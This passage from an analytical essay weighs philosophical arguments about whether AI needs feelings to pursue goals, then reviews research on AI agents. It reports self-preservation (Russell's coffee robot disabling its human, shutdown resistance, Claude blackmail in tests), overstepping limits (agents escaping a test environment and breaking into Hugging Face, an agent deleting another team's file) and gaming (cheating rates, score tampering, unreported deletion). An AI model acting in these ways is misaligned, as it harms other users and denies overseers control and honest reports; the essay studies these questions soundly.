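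Boden's view still has defenders. Harvey (2024) argues that AI developers have mostly built tools with no motivations of their own, so any blame for a robot takeover would belong to the human users, since "the robots could not care less". In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo says that to care about its survival, a machine would need a body that has to keep itself going and could fail. He imagines a robot whose skills fade unless it uses them, but which can overheat when it does. Such a robot would put its own existence ahead of the tasks people give it, and might refuse to go to Mars because of the risk.

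The Quanta essayist concludes that self-preservation therefore cannot be a mere subgoal. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton thinks it can, because he expects any sufficiently intelligent agent to realise that it must survive to achieve the goals people give it. The essayist's conclusion does not follow, because Di Paolo explains what it would take to value survival for its own sake, whereas Hinton, like Bostrom, is describing survival as a means.

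### Pinker on intelligence and motivation

Pinker first made this objection in his answer to Edge.org's 2015 question about machines that think. In a passage that Torres quotes, he wrote that AI disaster stories "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He defined intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and treated the goal itself as separate. In his 2019 essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he traced the alpha-male psychology to natural selection, the competitive process that produced human intelligence. He argued that human reasoning therefore comes bundled with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources, while machines have no such history.

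None of this supports premise 2. In the same essay, Pinker explained purpose as control guided by the difference between the current state of the world and a goal state, a process that involves no feeling.

Pinker's separation of goals from intelligence is also close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. But Pinker infers that a very intelligent machine need not want power, while Bostrom infers that it need not want anything good for people, so they reach opposite conclusions about danger. Both inferences are sound. They disagree about what a machine with a harmless-sounding goal would do to achieve it. We can learn little about that from human evolution, because a machine could work out that resources are useful without inheriting the taste for amassing them that a primate may have.

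Pinker also addressed this problem in the 2019 essay, using examples such as an AI that floods a town because its only instruction was to maintain the water level behind a dam. He called such scenarios self-refuting because they require people brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control without testing it, and an AI brilliant enough to rewire brains but too stupid to understand what people meant. He argued that weighing conflicting goals and interpreting a speaker's intentions are part of intelligence.

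The point about testing is reasonable, although it depends on people being careful. The point about stupidity conflicts with Pinker's own distinction, since he wrote in 2015 that "Being smart is not the same as wanting something". A machine could understand that nobody wanted the town flooded and still act only on the water level. Part of his confidence also came from the AI of 2019, which he described, in terms that are now out of date, as confined to problems that need no stepwise or abstract reasoning.

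### The coffee robot

In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in September 2019, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, argued that AI never had to evolve, so it never developed the survival instinct that leads animals to dominate others. They said that intelligence doesn't create a drive to dominate, just as horns don't. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the long argument that began when LeCun posted the article on Facebook and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied with an example.

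Russell described a simple mathematical model of a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off before it fetches the coffee, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. If the coffee is worth 1 point, the chance of a shutdown is 1 per cent and pressing the button carries no penalty, the robot's expected reward is 0.99 points if it leaves the human alone and 1 point if it presses the button. The reasoning is the same as for Omohundro's chess robot. Russell stressed that nobody had given the robot emotions or a survival instinct.

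Zador objected that killing people is risky because others may retaliate. That risk can change the robot's choice. If pressing the button brings a 5 per cent chance that someone else stops the robot, its expected score is only 0.95 points and it should leave the human alone. Russell answered that this changes the problem he had set. Zador also suggested that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch. This did not reassure Russell, because a robot that nobody can switch off is one of the outcomes he wants to prevent.

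LeCun answered that the robot's "self-preservation instinct disappears" once it has delivered the coffee, so its owner can then turn it off. He thus conceded that the robot has a reason to stay on until then. He also argued that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. They could add terms to the objective when problems appeared, and build a second machine to stop the first. He compared Russell's worry to saying that cars without brakes would kill people, which is true but gives no reason to expect anyone to build such cars.

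By this stage LeCun was no longer relying on the absence of drives, and the dispute was about engineering. He said that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell took the episode as proof that capable people do give powerful systems the wrong objective, while LeCun saw an ordinary mistake that people had corrected. Both were right about Facebook, but Russell worries about a machine that would stop engineers from changing its objective, and Facebook's software did nothing to stop them.

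In the 2026 Quanta essay, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell doubts that an intelligent system given a goal would start accumulating resources or making sure that nobody can stop it, because a person who goes to get someone a coffee does neither. That is a fair criticism of the more extreme scenarios, but people, unlike Russell's robot, care about many things besides coffee. Even a person fetching coffee also takes steps to stay safe, such as looking before crossing the road. Mitchell also warns that AI systems with access to someone's bank account could do catastrophic harm even if they were only role-playing.

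LeCun has since moved further from the idea that machines should have no drives. In August 2025 he proposed building empathy and submission to humans into AI systems as fixed objectives, which he compared to the instincts and drives of animals. Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, who moderated the 2019 exchange, has moved towards the idea of machines without drives. At a summit in Delhi in February 2026, according to the blog post *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), he said that AI systems should make predictions without any goal, because goals could give them drives and desires. He worries that goals alone are enough to produce something like desire, whereas Chorost thought that machines needed feelings before they could have goals.

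The evolutionary argument is reassuring only as long as AI systems do not evolve. *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) calls it strange that people who fear selfish machines usually appeal to instrumental convergence and seldom to natural selection, which is very good at producing hardy pests. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich argued that AI development has so far been more like domestication, because people choose which systems to keep and can favour docile ones. They accepted that systems which reproduced and competed without supervision could be very dangerous. In *What Does AI Want?*, where he answers that AI wants "nothing much", Boudry reports that three biologists and AI scholars have since disputed this optimism in a paper on "Evolvable AI".

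This is a problem for Chorost's proposal in premise 4, because a lethal environment full of robots that copy themselves would create the process that Pinker, Zador and LeCun hold responsible for the urge to dominate.

### Shermer's combination and Torres's reply

Michael Shermer, the publisher of Skeptic magazine, used both kinds of argument in his March 2017 Scientific American column, *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*. His third reason for doubting AI disaster scenarios was Pinker's point about alpha males. His fourth was that a computer that "wants" something must have emotions, for which he quoted Chorost. These reasons are hard to reconcile. If purpose is only a kind of feedback control, as Pinker holds, then machines can have goals without emotions and premise 2 is false. If Chorost is right, an unfeeling machine pursues nothing, so it makes no difference whether it evolved.

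Torres was replying to a longer article, *Why Artificial Intelligence is Not an Existential Threat*, which Shermer published in Skeptic the same year. Shermer claimed there that an AI without feelings could not do anything. Torres called this "perhaps the most egregious error" in the article and answered with the runaway bulldozer and Häggström's heat-seeking missile, both of which refute the claim as Shermer put it.

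They are less successful against premise 1, because neither machine plans around resistance. A pilot can sometimes lure even the missile away with a flare, because it steers toward heat and cannot anticipate a trick. Torres's comparison with ants comes closer to Bostrom's worry. Builders destroy ant colonies without hating ants, because they are more powerful and want the land for houses. But builders have feelings, so Chorost could accept the comparison. Russell's robot is the better reply to premise 1, since it acts against a person because that person might interfere.

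Shermer repeated the argument in an article Skeptic published in July 2024. He again quoted Chorost's line that an AI without feelings will be "unable to want to do anything at all" and added Pinker's point about evolved drives. Earlier in the article, however, he mentioned IBM's computer Watson, which beat the champions Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter at the quiz show Jeopardy! even though both were trying to stop it. Shermer wrote that Watson did not even know it was playing a game, much less feel any glory in winning.

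## Chorost's claim and systems trained by reinforcement learning

Watson answered quiz questions and did little else. By late 2026 many AI systems worked as agents, which take a task from a user and carry it out over many steps. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, a method that makes behaviour more likely when it earns a higher numerical score. DeepMind had already used the method for AlphaGo when Chorost wrote, but it now helps produce systems that act on real computers and websites. These systems are a much better test of his claim than spell-checkers and missiles.

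### How reinforcement learning works

Training repeats three steps. The model acts, for example by making a move in a game or writing code. A person or program scores the result. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that high-scoring actions become more likely.

A toy program with a single parameter, θ, can move left or right. It moves right with probability *p* = 1/(1 + e^−θ), which is 50 per cent when θ starts at 0. A move to the right scores 1 and a move to the left scores 0. Under one standard rule, with the step size set to 1, each move to the right raises θ by the score times (1 − *p*). The first such move raises θ by 0.5, and the probability of moving right rises to 62 per cent. The second raises θ by another 0.38, and the probability reaches 71 per cent. Moves to the left leave θ unchanged because they score 0. After enough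 rounds, the program almost always moves right.

The technical name for the score is "reward". In the toy example, the reward is only a 1 that the training software uses to work out how far to change θ. The program never receives the 1. Only the larger θ remains afterwards, so the program will still go right if the developers stop scoring. Despite its name, then, reward need not give a trained model the pleasure that Chorost thought machines lacked, and the model need not be trying to get reward.

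A model can also learn to pursue something other than what earned the reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, recall a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes an older program that earned points at checkpoints in a boat race. It circled the checkpoints endlessly instead of finishing the course.

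Some models may still learn to pursue the reward itself, by acting on what they predict a grader will approve. This is hard to detect. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), points out that such a model behaves exactly like one with the intended goal whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The researchers therefore trained models on invented documents that changed their beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model that pursued reward would have it as a goal only in the functional sense, and the method would not show that the model enjoyed getting it.

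Language models such as Claude and OpenAI's GPT series first learn to predict text from an enormous collection of human writing. Reinforcement learning comes later, as part of turning the text predictor into an assistant. A tendency in the finished model can come from either stage.

### Two observable tests

Without the word "want", Chorost's premise 1, on what makes an AI a threat, gives two tests that an observer can apply to any system:

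- Does it pursue an outcome across many steps?
- Does it find ways round obstacles?

A system that fails either test could hardly do what Bostrom describes, but passing both does not make a system dangerous, since the danger also depends on the outcome, the system's skill and what it can access. AlphaGo passed both, but only within Go. For an agent with access to a computer network, the obstacles can include rules and security measures that people put in place to stop it.

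An incident in July 2026 meets both tests outside a game. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that a group of OpenAI agents escaped a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. The agents pursued one outcome through several stages, and neither the controlled environment nor Hugging Face's defences stopped them.

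Other evidence is milder or more disputed. In 2025 the nonprofit Palisade Research reported that some models had resisted shutdown, but researchers at Google DeepMind attributed the behaviour to unclear instructions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around restrictions on real websites, with minimal real-world impact.

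### Stated preferences

A system whose aims changed every time someone reworded a question would probably make little progress on a long plan. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for stable preferences in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed each model two descriptions at a time and made it choose one, repeating each pair in the reverse order to control for any tendency to pick the first.

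Next they looked for utilities that would explain the choices. Their statistical model gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ². The probability that a language model picks *x* over *y* is then Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the average utility of *x* is one point higher than that of *y* and each variance is 0.5, the language model should pick *x* about 84 per cent of the time.

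Utilities of this kind predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. In the largest models, preferences were circular in less than 1 per cent of sampled triples, meaning that the model preferred *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. Random choices would be circular 25 per cent of the time.

The researchers also tested whether models valued things as means to an end. In each of 20 scenarios, two starting situations could lead to a good or bad ending with different probabilities, such as a 70 per cent chance of the good ending from one and 20 per cent from the other. The value that larger models placed on a starting situation more closely matched the value of its likely endings. This pattern disappeared when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities, so the models were responding to plausible cause and effect.

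The results on power only partly fit instrumental convergence. Models moderately favoured outcomes that gave an AI power without coercion, but this preference was no stronger in larger models. Most larger models strongly disfavoured coercive power. Larger models were also less accepting of future changes to their preferences than smaller ones. This resembles the tendency to protect present goals, although Mazeika and colleagues say it does not show that any model actively resists such changes.

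They found that OpenAI's GPT-4o would give up roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) compared the same 11 countries using two answer scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, GPT-4o again favoured some nationalities. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, it chose the midpoint in every comparison.

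That result badly weakens the claim about nationalities. It weakens the claim about coherence less, because Khan and colleagues did not repeat the 500-outcome experiment and they accept that preferences may be stable in narrow cases. Their other experiments are stronger evidence against coherence. Across five models, trivial changes such as reversing the order of the answer options often moved survey answers by more than the typical difference between countries. GPT-4o and the other models also judged job applicants' cover letters differently when asked to give an explanation before a rating.

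Both papers mostly record what models say they would choose. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models named their highest-utility option over 60 per cent of the time when answering open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, but these answers don't show how the models would act. Neither paper isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that large models have similar preferences because they learned from much the same text.

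### Cheating and training

Experiments with agents give more direct evidence on obstacles. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models cybersecurity exercises in which they had to find a hidden "flag" within set limits, and counted any forbidden or out-of-scope shortcut as cheating. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1 per cent of its 475 runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1 per cent. When AISI asked the models afterwards, they described their actions as wrong less than half the time, possibly because some had misunderstood the rules.

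Every model cheated, but Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives reason to doubt that any training toward a goal produces cheating. The tracker, which the security startup launched in December 2026, measures how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

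The rates below, from Gray Swan and InternetUA, cover the whole range.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

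The rates for three models from one developer range from 8 to nearly 63 per cent, so building capable agents does not always produce the tendency to the same degree. AISI similarly concluded from its own tests that cheating is "substantially shaped by the specifics of the techniques used to train the model", in a passage quoted by The Decoder. Gray Swan's figures cannot show which techniques matter, because the models also differ in size, age and much else.

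This does not refute Omohundro's argument, because he allowed that designers can counteract a drive, and OpenAI and Anthropic may have done so better. But that qualification also makes his claim hard to test on finished products, because any low rate can be attributed to successful counteraction. Deleting another team's file is also not an attempt to survive or gain power. The tracker measures something close to the second test, and it measures the drives on Omohundro's list only indirectly.

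The spread in cheating rates is harder for Chorost to account for. The highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest, yet in his view none of these models feels anything, so feelings cannot explain the difference between Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.2 Astra. Premise 3 therefore would not help someone decide which agent to trust with shared storage.

An agent's behaviour depends on its circumstances as well as its training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six models. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and had no record of teammates' work, 33 per cent cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent cheated. The effect carried over to a new problem with an empty record. Of the agents that had earlier seen a cheat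 accepted, 70 per cent cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen nothing. An agent's goals, in the functional sense, can therefore change with what it has just read, much more easily than an animal's hunger changes.

Most of this cheating did little harm. In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) worries that models will also cheat when more is at stake. Anthropic research from August 2026 gives this some support. According to InternetUA, it found that models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

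Self-preserving behaviour may have a different origin. Earlier Claude models sometimes resorted to blackmail in tests. Anthropic blames internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in its own survival, and says that its newer models no longer behave this way, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. If Anthropic is right, these models were imitating fictional machines more than working out, as the chess robot does, that survival is useful. That is a reason not to treat every such incident as instrumental convergence. But it doesn't support premise 2, because imitation requires no more feeling than calculation does.

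### Emotion-like representations

Chorost might have been more interested in research on what happens inside these models. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for representations of emotion in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion, and recorded its internal activity as it processed the stories. For each emotion, they averaged the activity and subtracted the average across all the emotions. This gave a pattern characteristic of that emotion, which they call an emotion vector.

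The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. Their activity changed when researchers took a user's message about taking a painkiller and changed only the number of milligrams, raising it from a safe dose to a dangerous one. In records of the model's reinforcement learning, some vectors became active when the model met an obstacle. The "frustrated" vector did so when a program's interface did not respond as expected, and the "panicked" vector when the interface was stuck or the data seemed contradictory.

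To test whether the vectors affect behaviour, the researchers asked the model to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and ranked the activities with Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, formatting tables 1374 and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Then, for half of the activities, they strengthened one vector while the model read about the activity. Strengthening "blissful" raised those activities' scores by an average of 212 points, and strengthening "hostile" lowered them by an average of 303. On the usual Elo scale, a gain of 212 points means that an activity previously chosen half the time over an alternative would be chosen about 77 per cent of the time.

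Strengthening the "desperate" vector also made the model more likely to blackmail and cheat, while strengthening the "calm" vector made it less likely to do so. The effect of emotion on conduct in this model depends heavily on which emotion it is, whereas Chorost expected feeling to lead machines toward morality.

Sofroniew and colleagues call these states "functional emotions" and say that they do not imply subjective experience. Their caution is reasonable, because the model learned the patterns largely from human writing, and the same vectors represent the emotions of the user, a fictional character or the assistant. The vectors also seem to follow whatever emotion is relevant to the next few words, whereas a person who gets terrible news stays sad for some time. The model has no racing heart or stress hormones either. None of this proves that the model feels nothing, and the experiments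 were not designed to settle the question.

Chorost's argument has a problem whether or not the states are felt. If they are unfelt, then something other than feeling can shift a system's preferences and push it toward blackmail, whereas under premise 2 only feeling can have effects of this kind. If they are felt, premise 3 is false, and so is premise 4, because the feelings arose from text prediction and further training without any population of robots struggling to survive. Chorost could fairly reply that the patterns derive from the writing of creatures that do feel. Human feeling would then be part of the history of the model's behaviour, but the model itself would not need to feel anything.

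### Behaviour without wanting

Chorost's best defence is to accept all these results and deny that they involve wanting. He could argue that an agent can delete a file without longing for free space, or break into another company without craving the answers it is looking for. If wanting means having a feeling, he may well be right. No experiment described here detects a feeling, and researchers who say that a model "prefers" or "tries" are usually describing its choices.

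The defence preserves premise 2 by making it a claim about the meaning of "want", but Chorost then has to give up premise 1. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had enough impetus, of whatever kind, to act. If they did so without wanting anything, then a system that wants nothing can still exceed its limits.

Chorost could fall back on the claim that systems without feelings lack persistence. A hungry animal keeps looking for food, while GPT-4o's ranking of nationalities vanished when someone added a neutral answer, and Vaid's agents changed their conduct after seeing one teammate's work. This is a more plausible source of reassurance, and many current models may have goals too shallow to sustain a long campaign against people. But developers want agents that stay on task for longer, and can train them to do so without giving them feelings. Any safety that comes from a lack of persistence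 could disappear as the products improve.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from agents working on tasks that people gave them. Anthropic said in September 2026 that in several harmful cybersecurity incidents its models "never deviated from attempting to solve the exercises they were given". Chorost can reasonably point out that nobody has observed a model deciding, unprompted, to cover the Earth in solar panels. But people could also have given Bostrom's machine its goal.
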